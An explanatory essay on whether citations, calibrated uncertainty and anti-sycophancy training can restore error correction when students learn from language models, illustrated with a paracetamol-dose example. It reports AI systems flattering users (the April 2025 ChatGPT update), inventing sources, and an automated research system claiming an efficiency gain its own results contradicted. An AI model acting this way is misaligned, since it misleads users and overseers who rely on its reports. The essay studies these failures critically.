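# Source trails, uncertainty flags and resistance to sycophancy in AI systems: can they be made reliable enough to restore error correction?

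## What makes a source correctable, and how a language model answers

Error correction means noticing a false claim, challenging it and replacing it. Schools, courts and scientific journals depend on it because they all make mistakes. It usually relies on readers who habitually follow a claim back to its evidence, ask how sure the source is, and argue when something looks wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many of the questions that people used to take to a teacher or a reference book, and they make each of these habits harder. Developers and researchers have proposed three remedies: citations that a reader can follow, statements of confidence that match how often the model is right, and training that discourages models from telling users what they want to hear. Whether these can work well enough to restore error correction is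 still unclear, and depends on readers and companies as well as the software.

Suppose a nursing student believes that an adult may take 6 g of paracetamol a day. (The usual limit is 4 g; more can damage the liver.) A teacher who hears this will say that it is wrong and explain why. If the figure came from a misprint in a textbook, the student can still catch the error by checking the drug reference that the book cites, which gives a different number. A reader can then tell the publisher, and the author can correct the next edition.

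The mistaken dose is an example from Michael Rowe and Lambert Schuwirth (2026), in *Research companion notes (2026-04-12)*. The two health professions educators argue in a draft essay that imperfect AI tutors can still teach well. They note that reviewers of widely used science textbooks have found numerous factual errors. Students learn from these books anyway, because later practice, exams, classmates and instructors correct many of the misconceptions they pick up.

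### Three features of an accountable source

The teacher and the textbook share what Rowe calls "epistemic accountability". In a short note with that title, he defines it as the structural features that let people challenge a source's claims, trace them to evidence and judge them against the source's track record. He lists three such features and thinks language models weaken all of them.

Interrogability means that a student can ask a teacher to justify a claim, and the teacher must then defend it or withdraw it. Rowe argues that this exchange tends to go wrong with a language model. Models lean towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user against the evidence. A student who wrongly types that the maximum dose is 6 g may get agreement instead of a correction.

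Traceability means a reader can follow a textbook's claim to its origin, or check a lecturer's claim against the lecturer's publications and the wider literature. Chatbots often answer without references, and when they do give references, some are inaccurate or describe works that do not exist.

Teachers, textbook authors and clinicians damage their professional reputations if they keep getting things wrong. Rowe objects that a language model loses nothing by being wrong, and that because each conversation stands alone, the learner has no accumulated record to judge how far to trust it.

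The claim that errors have no consequences needs some qualification, since companies suffer when a model behaves badly in public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a long public apology for a ChatGPT update that the company began withdrawing four days after it started the rollout. But the embarrassment followed a pattern of behaviour large enough for many people to notice. A single wrong dose that one student sees in one conversation embarrasses nobody. The document also supports Rowe's point about track records, since OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of the model, GPT-4o, in about a year. A student learning from experience when to trust it would have been doing so while the model kept changing.

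Rowe accepts that developers can make an individual system more accountable, but he leaves open whether the necessary mechanisms can be "made reliable enough, and adopted consistently enough" to restore the error correction that learners now depend on. He thinks the problem is most pressing in fields such as health and law, where an undetected error does real damage and students are poorly equipped to tell when a plausible answer is false.

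### How a model comes to give an answer

Some of these weaknesses follow from how developers build the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for one family of models. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code for these models in full, which makes them a convenient example.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in this case. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this across the whole collection. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. A large model learns to spell because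 spelling follows regular patterns, but a person's birthday follows none. If the date appears rarely in the text, the model has little information about it beyond what birthdays generally look like. It can then produce a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact.

Pretraining also explains the missing trail, because it produces a set of weights with no index from a claim back to the documents behind it. Ettinger and colleagues say that their release lets researchers trace a model's reasoning back to its training data, but this works only because they published the data. It is also a tool for researchers, and does not give a nursing student a footnote to open.

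A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it to answer them through supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises as collecting example prompts with replies worth imitating and continuing the same next-token training on those pairs. People write some of the replies and existing models write others. The model learns the length and tone of a good answer and how to handle a request. It can also learn to sound well informed on subjects it learned poorly in pretraining, because the training measures only how closely its wording matches the example.

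Preference training uses judgements of which of two replies is better. One common method fits a separate "reward model" to these judgements so that it can score new replies, then trains the language model by trial and error to get higher scores. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The practice is current. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

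A person comparing two replies may prefer the one that agrees with them. The April 2025 ChatGPT update shows how this can happen. OpenAI scores replies on several signals, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The resulting model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In a small trial before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

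For some tasks, developers can replace human preferences with a rule. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether a reply followed a formatting instruction, and developers can train a model directly against that check. The Olmo 3 reasoning models go through such a stage after fine-tuning and preference training. Such a rule is much harder to write for a sentence about what a court decided or a drug trial showed.

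The last step, retrieval, happens when the user asks the question. Many systems now run a search and add text from the pages they find to the model's input before it writes its answer. A deep research agent repeats this over many pages before it writes a report with citations. Retrieval makes a real trail possible, since the answer could have come from identifiable pages, but it does not guarantee one, because the model still writes the answer token by token, drawing on its weights as well as on the pages. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, that how a model weighs several conflicting pages "remains largely opaque".

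### The three mechanisms

A source trail is the record that lets a reader go from a claim in an answer to the evidence for it, which should restore traceability. Two properties of a citation matter, and it can have either without the other. Citation support means that the cited page contains what the sentence claims. Citation faithfulness means that the model drew the claim from that page, rather than producing it from its weights and attaching the page afterwards. A student checking the paracetamol limit mostly needs support, because a page that gives 4 g backs up the claim however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know what an answer is based on, for instance because one of the cited studies has since turned out to be fraudulent.

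An uncertainty flag is any indication of how likely an answer is to be wrong. It may be a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", or an abstention (declining to answer or replying "I don't know"). The standard for a flag is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be right. A model can be calibrated without being right often. If it is correct half the time and always reports 50%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its flags don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Flags restore part of interrogability, because they show how sure the model is before the student asks. They also partly substitute for a track record, because they help the reader judge when to be careful.

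Resistance to sycophancy should restore the rest of interrogability. Rowe's teacher must defend a claim or retract it, and a good teacher knows which to do. A model must likewise avoid unsupported yielding, where it drops a correct answer because the user objects without offering new evidence. It must also keep rational updating, where it replaces a wrong answer when the user supplies real evidence. Training for only one of these can undermine the other. A model that never changed its answer would avoid unsupported yielding, but nobody could correct it.

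None of the three directly restores reputational penalties. A model that cites its sources, reports its confidence and resists sycophancy still loses nothing when it misleads someone. Marchal and colleagues observe that human experts owe their credibility partly to external arrangements such as peer review, professional incentives to be truthful and penalties for dishonesty. If AI systems are to have something similar, people will have to build it outside the model.

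### What "reliable enough" would mean

Rowe's question is easier to handle with a little arithmetic. Suppose that a share *e* of a model's claims is wrong. Some share *s* of those errors comes with a signal, meaning anything that gives the reader a reason to check, such as a low confidence figure or a citation that does not match. Readers act on a share *n* of the signals, by opening the source, asking someone or challenging the model. A share *r* of those actions ends with the right claim in place of the wrong one. The share of claims that are wrong and stay wrong is then

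*e*(1 − *s* · *n* · *r*).

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are wrong. At the starting point, the system signals 60 of those, readers act on 18 of the signals, and about 14 errors get repaired, leaving roughly 86.

| Invented case | *e* | *s* | *n* | *r* | Still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.6% |
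| System signals more errors | 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 7.8% |
| Readers act on more signals | 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7.1% |
| Both improvements | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.7% |
| Half as many errors to begin with | 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.3% |

Because the three shares multiply, the share of errors repaired can't exceed the lowest of them. If readers act on only 30% of signals, 7% of claims would still be wrong even with perfect signalling and repair. Raising *n* helps more than raising *s* in the table because *n* starts lower and has more room to rise; raising either by the same proportion would have the same effect. To repair half of all errors, three equal shares would each have to be about 0.8.

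Halving the error rate, shown in the last row of the table, does more good than any of the improvements in correction, but it leaves correction as weak as before, with 86% of the remaining errors still surviving. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes system-side measures, which make errors rarer, from user-side measures such as citations, labels and uncertainty cues, which mostly change how people respond to an answer. The paper calls the evidence that warnings change behaviour weak and mixed, which is a reason not to assume a high *n*.

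Rowe and Schuwirth use a cruder version of the same calculation. In a worked example about a pharmacology tutor, they multiply an error rate of 13% by the 68% of students who use the tutor and an "error persistence" of 20%, to get a loss of 1.8 percentage points. In the formula above, 20% persistence would need *s* · *n* · *r* to equal 0.8, or about 0.93 for each share if all three were equal. Their figure is less optimistic than this suggests, because it allows for correction by exams, classmates and instructors as well as the tutor's own signals. Still, they say that the correction rates behind their argument come from errors in traditional sources, and that nobody has measured whether errors from AI systems get corrected at the same rate.

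The same calculation covers the second half of Rowe's question, about consistent adoption. If only half the answers a student reads come from systems with working signals, the average *s* in the starting case falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and 9.3% of claims stay wrong.

The formula ignores correct claims that a reader abandons after a mistaken warning. It also treats *s* and *n* as independent when they are not, because false alarms lower *n*. Hospitals have long seen this with software that warns clinicians about drug interactions and doses. *Alert fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how large numbers of alerts meant to improve safety can raise the chance of harm to patients, and it rates the alerts as modestly effective at best.

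The same could happen to uncertainty flags. Suppose the system in the starting case flags 60 of the 100 wrong claims and 90 of the 900 correct ones (these numbers are invented too). Two flags in five then point to a real error. The developer lowers the threshold to catch 90 of the wrong claims, but the system now also flags 270 correct ones, so only one flag in four points to a real error. If readers respond by acting on 20% of the flags instead of 30%, the gain disappears, and 8.6% of claims stay wrong, as before.

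## The view that accountability can be built into the model

Rowe lists what a language model lacks compared with a teacher, and Marchal and colleagues treat a similar list as a specification for engineers. Their subject is "epistemic AI agents", systems that pursue questions without sustained human input and change what other people read and believe. A deep research agent whose reports other people cite comes close to this description. Marchal and colleagues set aside whether such a system really has beliefs, and argue that if it reliably behaves as an honest expert would, it does the expert's job.

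This view assumes that models flatter, guess and cite badly because of how developers train them and design the products around them, and that developers can make different choices. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made a detailed case for this in *Truthful AI* (2021), a year before ChatGPT came out. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. It had learned to imitate human writing, which includes this superstition, so Evans and colleagues expected a larger model trained the same way to keep repeating it. A system trained to win clicks could likewise learn to produce falsehoods without anyone intending it. They proposed changing the training by giving more weight to textbooks and scientific papers, labelling texts for accuracy, making the model retrieve facts from reliable sources, and rewarding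 answers that careful judges find true.

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users fits the premise, since OpenAI had changed the reward signals shortly before. But it shows only that training choices can make a model worse, not how far better choices could reduce the problem. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody yet knew how to build systems that consistently met a high standard.

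### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal and colleagues want developers to demonstrate an agent's competence before releasing it widely. Each field would have an agreed threshold, and experts would supervise the tests and try to make the agent fail. Besides recalling facts, the agent should separate established findings from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why experts disagree where they do. It should also keep up with events, so that when it learns of a new pope, it also revises what it says about the Church's positions. If agents come to know more than people in some field, examiners will have no answer key, so Marchal and colleagues propose that examiners judge the agent's reasoning instead.

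Marchal and colleagues put a lot of weight on falsifiability, meaning that an agent lays out a claim so that somebody could show it to be wrong. With a citation, the reader knows where to look. They also want an audit trail showing how the agent reached its conclusion, which tools it used and how it decided which sources to accept. On request, the agent should state how much weight it gave to each piece of conflicting evidence and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. They compare the result to the methods section of a scientific paper.

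They suggest calculating the weights with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. This would measure how much the answer changes when a given source is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the sources. Calculating this exactly for ten sources would require testing 1,024 combinations, so a working system would have to approximate. Asking the model how much weight it gave each source takes far less computation, but the reply is also generated text and may not reflect the actual weights.

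The same worry applies to the whole trail. Marchal and colleagues accept that the reasoning today's models write out can be a plausible story about an answer they reached some other way. Checking whether the written reasoning matches the real process would take advances in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and they don't promise that these methods will work on the largest models. I think the problem is less damaging than it looks, because a reader can test a step without knowing whether the model took it. Evans and colleagues make the same point about explanations that don't reflect the actual process.

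An ordinary activity log shows less than an audit trail. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a run of The AI Scientist, an automated research system that was asked to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but the new method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The system's paper still reported improved efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but reviewers needed hours to work out how the system had got from those results to that claim.

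Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily someone can audit a report. In their example, an agent investigates whether letting a model look up documents makes its long answers more accurate. The agent finds four sources and makes three claims, and two of the sources contradict claims in the report.

| Measure | Definition | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning linked to sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
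| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | no figure | no figure |

The perfect scores illustrate the measures but do not show how a real system would perform. The third measure counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never finds the dissenting study can still score 1.0.

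The last of Marchal and colleagues' three properties is epistemically virtuous behaviour, which means avoiding false statements, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge, and revising a view when the evidence changes. They say that present agents pursue accuracy only because it is rewarded, as when a model tries to satisfy a factuality score by checking that a citation exists. They would also reward agents for looking for evidence against their own answers and for reporting uncertainty accurately. One way to do the latter is to change how tests score guesses. An agent would lose reward if it reached its goal by misleading a person or another agent.

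### Following one claim through the infrastructure

Marchal and colleagues also propose infrastructure around the agents, and the paracetamol question shows how the parts would fit together. Suppose the nursing student asks a study assistant for the adult daily limit. The assistant consults two other agents, one run by the publisher of a drug reference and one that searches the open web. (The case is invented.)

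Each agent first presents a credential, a cryptographically secured record of who owns it, which model version it runs and what its main training data were. *AgentDID* (2026) describes how an agent might get one. The person or company that controls the agent registers a unique identifier for it. The agent then sends signed claims about itself to an issuer, which confirms who controls it and sends test queries to the tools it says it can use. Credentials can also restrict an agent to the tools and data its task requires. Here, the assistant can use them to confirm that the reference agent belongs to the publisher, but not that the dose it gives is right.

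The answers then arrive with signed provenance chains, which record who made a piece of content, with what technology and from what inputs. The reference agent returns 4 g, with a chain leading to the current edition of the drug reference. The web agent returns 6 g, with a chain leading to lecture notes that copied a misprinted textbook. The signatures let the assistant detect whether anyone altered the signed records on the way.

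A chain can still mislead if its parts refer to different versions. Suppose an editor approves an entry that gives a limit of 4 g, with a lower limit for patients with liver disease, and a later edit drops the qualification. The evidence and approval are genuine, but they belong to the earlier wording. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) design a protocol to prevent this in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*. It issues a single-use permit for one exact version only after six separate checks pass, and any meaningful edit requires a new permit. In their computer models of the protocol, all 76 unsafe configurations produced the expected failures. The protocol has not yet been tested in real publishing.

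A standard log records the assistant's exact query, its credentials and its purpose. It also records each reply, with a signature and a summary of the sources and how the agent weighted them. Marchal and colleagues want this log to be immutable. But the systems reviewed in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, write, as described, to logs that whoever runs the agent could later edit, cut or reorder. A developer can still use such logs to find bugs, but an outsider can't rely on them to check the developer.

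Someone also has to be able to read the log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a prototype that runs alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and saves its messages, commands and outputs. A second model groups these records and draws links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports", so that a reviewer can trace the final claim back to a file or a test. Fixed rules extract the records, but the links are the second model's interpretation. The prototype keeps the two separate so that a reviewer can tell the agent's mistakes from mistakes in the tracing.

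The student's assistant now has two conflicting doses. It calls a verifier agent, which receives both logs, traces 6 g to the misprint and 4 g to the current reference, and chooses 4 g. The verifier records its reasoning in a log that others can audit. The student sees the dose, the source, the reason for rejecting 6 g and the warning about liver disease. If the publisher later revised the limit, the chains would help identify answers that had relied on the old one.

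The example works because the agents disagreed. If both had relied on the misprint, they would not have called the verifier, and every signature would have been valid. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that these mechanisms "mainly address transparency rather than veracity". *AI Identity* (2026) adds that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but cannot prove why it acts as it does.

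Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which a checker in commercial use accepted 291 of 302 answers that the study had labelled unsupported. A simpler method that compared answers directly with their sources accepted only 41, though it also rejected more of the good answers. A tamper-proof record of the first checker's decisions would have included all 291 mistakes. In the earlier formula, this kind of infrastructure can raise *r*, the share of challenges that end in a repair, because people can use it to find where an error came in. It raises *s* only if the recorded judgements are good.

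### A standard for truthfulness

None of this penalizes anyone for a false answer, but a standard that Evans and colleagues propose would. They distinguish an honest system, which says only what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids saying what is false. They prefer to regulate truthfulness, partly because nobody can reliably inspect a model's beliefs, and partly because a system that gains from a falsehood could pass an honesty test by coming to believe it.

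No system can avoid every error, so the standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. For example, if an AI sales agent claimed that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one band, evaluators would first establish the facts, then ask comparable systems about the same hat. If nearly all of them gave a more accurate answer or admitted they didn't know, the claim was negligent. The standard rises as the systems used for comparison improve.

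Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on challenged statements afterwards. Penalties could fall on the developer or on whoever deployed the system. Evans and colleagues want severe falsehoods to count for much more than half-truths, so they suggest scoring each claim as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. One completely false claim would then count as much as two claims of accuracy 0.5 if *a* = 1, or eight such claims if *a* = 3.

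The proposal comes closest to error correction when it suggests that evaluators could require a system never to lie to defend an earlier error, and test this with automated follow-up questions. Users could ask similar questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind about what the system just told them. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification". It works only if the system answers such questions truthfully and the user thinks to ask them.

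They give several reasons for holding AI to a higher standard than people. Evaluators can test a system before release and record everything it says, whereas recording everything a person says would be intolerable surveillance. Some developers might eventually build systems that cannot be made to lie even by their owners. A badly drawn rule for machines also does less harm than one for people, because it does not restrict human speech.

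Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the body that decides what counts as true, or that its early mistakes could become precedent, especially if it relied on AI judges that it had itself certified. The standard would then obstruct the correction it was meant to support. Their safeguards include several independent evaluators, rulings that stay open to new evidence, and permission for a system to state almost any view with suitable caveats. That permission gives developers an incentive to hedge everything. Evans and colleagues expect users to find this irritating and developers to hedge less in response, but developers would also be under pressure to drop caveats that were warranted.

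### What the proponents concede

Marchal and colleagues see the same conflict between user satisfaction and what they call epistemic responsibility. An agent that offers a minority view or questions an assumption may strike its user as pedantic, and companies that earn money by retaining users have reason to avoid that. Some users do want to be challenged, so Marchal and colleagues raise the option of a marketplace of models with different approaches, clearly labelled and independently tested. But the people most in need of correction could still choose a model that doesn't offer it.

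Transparency can make a system harder to use, because long explanations take effort to read. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it had given one. They suggest interfaces that show a short answer first and let the reader open the evidence behind it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from an AI research group, includes a similar tool for tracing claims. It also suggests treating AI answers without sources as weak evidence, so that developers have a reason to provide sources. Forethought acknowledges that such tools do the most good when many people use them, and that most people won't seek them out.

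The infrastructure itself would reduce privacy. A chain that identifies everyone who created or authorised a piece of content would help readers judge it, but it would also help a government or employer watch those people. The scheme also needs wide adoption, because a missing label can cast doubt on good work, and even existing provenance standards cover only part of what people read.

Marchal and colleagues don't hold the strongest version of this view, that better models would be enough. They write that good outcomes "cannot be achieved by technical, model-level interventions alone". They also want schools to teach people how to question AI answers. They call for public and private funding for librarians, journalists and other knowledge workers, and for protected collections of human-checked knowledge. In medicine and law, they want the public to help decide how much error is too much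 for a system working on its own.

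## The view that design cannot supply what is missing

Some critics think that better engineering will not supply everything error correction needs. They argue that a language model has nothing to lose by being wrong, that every model must make errors, and that developers train models towards goals that compete with truth. A reader could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

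### A speaker with nothing at stake

A teacher who tells a nursing student the daily limit for paracetamol has to answer for the figure if it is wrong. Philosophers call this kind of telling "testimony", and many think the speaker's answerability is part of what entitles listeners to believe what they are told. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that anyone who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it.

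In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) apply the point to machines. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an act that commits the speaker to the claim's consequences and to defending it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't grasped what the words commit a speaker to. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If asserting requires responsibility, machines can't assert anything, and their output alone gives nobody a reason to believe it. Sparrow and Flenady compare this output to the squawk of Brandom's parrot, which is trained to say "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but is then responsible for that inference. On their view, a nurse who gives a wrong dose because "the machine said so" has an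 excuse for the mistake but was not justified in giving the dose.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) make a related charge in blunter terms in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who misrepresents the facts, and a bullshitter, who misrepresents what he is up to and may even be telling the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit because the program produces text that looks like an attempt at truth without any concern for truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids that dispute by judging only the output. If a system with no access to tracking data writes that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified, whatever is going on inside the system. This version is more useful for error correction because an outsider can check whether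 the system had the data, and because it gives engineers something to fix.

The obvious reply is that people learn from thermometers, which cannot be held responsible for their readings. As *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes, we check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements "fake testimony" but accepts part of this reply. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) quotes her view that travellers who discover that a machine is announcing the departure times still have good reason to believe them, since the announcement relays what somebody knows. In a talk abstract, *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023), Fricker extends the label to ChatGPT and asks whether fake testimony spreads information differently.

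Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, objects that a thermometer's makers vouch for its general reliability but not for today's reading of 38.2°C, whereas someone who tells you that the clinic is open vouches for that claim. Freiman and Miller answer with a story about a policeman who asks how his wife is by passing the question through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour. The reply, "She's fine", comes back the same way. The messengers are responsible only for passing the words on accurately, yet the policeman learns how his wife is.

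I think the story applies to a chatbot only when its answer has a source. The policeman's messages can be traced back to someone who knows, but an answer a chatbot gives from its weights may not be traceable to anyone. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of what people write more consistently than it preserves the details error correction needs, such as who said something, where it came from and what counted against it. Freiman and Miller were writing about machines with scripted output, and said they would have to rethink their account if machines went beyond their scripts, as chatbots since have.

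In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) grants that chatbots are generally reliable but argues that this isn't enough. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is reliable, but nobody should trust it if it nearly jams on every jump, because it could easily fail. Likewise, someone who concludes from the odds that a lottery ticket has lost will almost certainly be right, but doesn't know it until they read the result in the newspaper. Pritchard calls the missing property safety, which a belief has when it could not easily have been false. He argues that chatbots lack it because they can easily invent facts and sources, so believing something only because a chatbot wrote it never amounts to knowledge.

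Part of Pritchard's evidence is shaky. He takes chatbots' readiness to withdraw false claims as a sign that they are indifferent to truth, but when consultants in a Harvard study challenged a model's answers, it responded with flattery and other persuasion, as Axios reported in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). The sources that chatbots invent still support his conclusion. His parachute analogy also suggests a remedy, because skydivers carry a reserve, and readers have a similar backup if they open the cited page. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge from a chatbot if they check what it tells them, and he leaves open whether later systems could be safe without that check.

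### Whether the vendor can answer for it

Perhaps it doesn't matter that the model has nothing at stake, as long as its vendor does. Sparrow and Flenady allow something similar, since they think a machine's output can become a reason for belief when a suitably qualified person vouches for it. It may be enough that this person has a record of sound judgement and has seen the machine work reliably over time. They need not explain its inner workings.

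Courts can also hold a company liable for what its AI system does. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) cite the case in *Hallucination is Inevitable* as an example of financial loss. Gervais and Nay (2026) consider wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider in *The Phantom Agent*, and argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes while keeping people responsible for it.

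Air Canada had deployed its chatbot to deal with its own customers, so the passenger had clearly received the airline's advice. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) argues that ordinary chatbot use has no such "principal", meaning a person or organisation that the machine speaks for. Nobody at OpenAI wrote or approved the sentence about paracetamol that a student reads. A legislature could still make the company liable, for instance by adopting the rule against negligent falsehoods that Evans and colleagues propose. Sparrow and Flenady worry that it is unjust to hold people to claims they had no way to verify. Their worry seems to apply more strongly to a nurse whose hospital requires her to use the system than to the company that sells it.

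A vendor's reputation helps a reader only if past performance predicts future answers, and vendors replace their models every few months. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 76% | 54% |

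The last row is calculated from the others. A reader who knew only the older model's error rate would have expected almost three times as many errors as the newer model made. The accuracy figures alone would have shown almost no change. This replacement reduced errors, but an old record would be just as misleading if the next replacement increased them. A textbook's reputation carries over fairly well to a new edition because most of its sentences usually stay the same, whereas a new model can change any answer.

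Smaller changes are harder to detect. Suppose one version gets 2% of drug questions wrong and its replacement gets 4% wrong. Someone would need to check roughly 500 of the new model's answers to have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. A student won't do that, but a hospital or testing institute could do it for each release. Rowe is therefore right that an individual learner has no usable track record for the model, but an institution that keeps testing can build one.

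A vendor's habits carry over from one model to the next better than a model's score does. Readers can learn whether a vendor publishes unflattering results and how quickly it withdraws a bad update. This helps them decide whether to believe its published error rates, but it doesn't help the student know which answer to doubt.

### Error as a mathematical certainty

Xu and colleagues argue that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design. In their simplified world, a question is a string of characters, and a truth function *f* gives each string exactly one right answer. A model is a program that always produces some output. They say it hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one string wrong. Their proof uses a technique called diagonalisation:

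1. List every possible question as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
2. List the models as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training.
3. Find out what *h*₀ answers to *s*₀, and define the truth about *s*₀ as something different. Do the same for *h*₁ and *s*₁, and continue down the list.
4. The resulting truth function is computable, meaning that a program can work it out, because it only has to run the relevant model and return a different answer. Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

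Applied to the training stages of a single model, this shows that for any computable model, there is a computable truth function on which it errs. A stronger version makes the truth about each question *s*ᵢ differ from the answers of models *h*₀ to *h*ᵢ. Model *h*ₖ is then wrong about *s*ₖ and the infinitely many questions after it. Xu and colleagues also conclude that a model can't eliminate its errors by checking itself, and that combining several models doesn't help, because the combination is a bigger model.

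We can infer very little about paracetamol from this theorem. Its proof constructs a truth function that a given model will fail on, and gives no reason to think that the facts about drug doses form such a function. The proof also doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. A drug database that had to answer every possible string would fail in the same way, so the theorem can't explain why a chatbot's errors would be harder to correct than a database's.

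Xu and colleagues name some tasks that are too demanding for existing models, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. For length 40, that list has more than a trillion entries. But they acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems a model has the computing power to solve, and those problems presumably include most of what a nursing student asks. They also say their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or database.

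A model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong in practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* to argue against using the theorem to explain practical failures. As an invented example, suppose half of all users ask *s*₀, a quarter ask *s*₁, an eighth ask *s*₂ and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from *s*₂₀ onwards makes infinitely many errors, but only about one user in a million sees one. More users would see errors if a new drug or a changed guideline led many people to ask questions that used to be rare.

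OpenAI, summarising work by Adam Kalai and colleagues, rejects the inevitability of hallucination for a different reason: a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Xu and colleagues had already considered abstention, and agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they say that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong under some truth function.

The two positions are compatible. A program could look up maximum doses in a drug reference and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never make up a dose, but it would repeat any misprint in the reference and be useless for most questions. A useful system has to answer more than that, and allowing it to abstain does little good unless it can detect which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In the SimpleQA results, the newer model declined more than half the questions and was still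 wrong on 54% of those it answered.

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes uses. A system could assert or deny something only if it gave grounds that an auditor could check and the public could challenge. Otherwise, it would have to return "Undetermined". A confident guess of 4 g would break this rule even though it is correct. A system could still cite a misprinted textbook, but the reader would know where to look for the mistake.

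For practical purposes, the theorem rules out a guarantee that a general-purpose model trained only on examples will never be wrong. Textbooks don't have that guarantee either. The theorem is about *e* in the earlier formula, the share of claims that are wrong. It doesn't limit how many of those errors people can catch and repair.

### Truth and the competing goals

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that AI systems are "plausibility engines". Klein argues that their makers optimise for such things as speed, user satisfaction and task completion, and that optimising for anything other than truth will erode it. (Klein is also chief technology officer of an AI company, Scaled Cognition, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.)

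This claim is too strong if taken literally. A system trained only to avoid falsehoods could succeed by never answering, so developers need some other goal to make it useful. The goals also often agree. For example, a student who asks about a drug dose to pass an exam is best served by the correct answer. The goals conflict when a user would prefer a false answer, or when the true one would take longer to find or require admitting that a task had failed.

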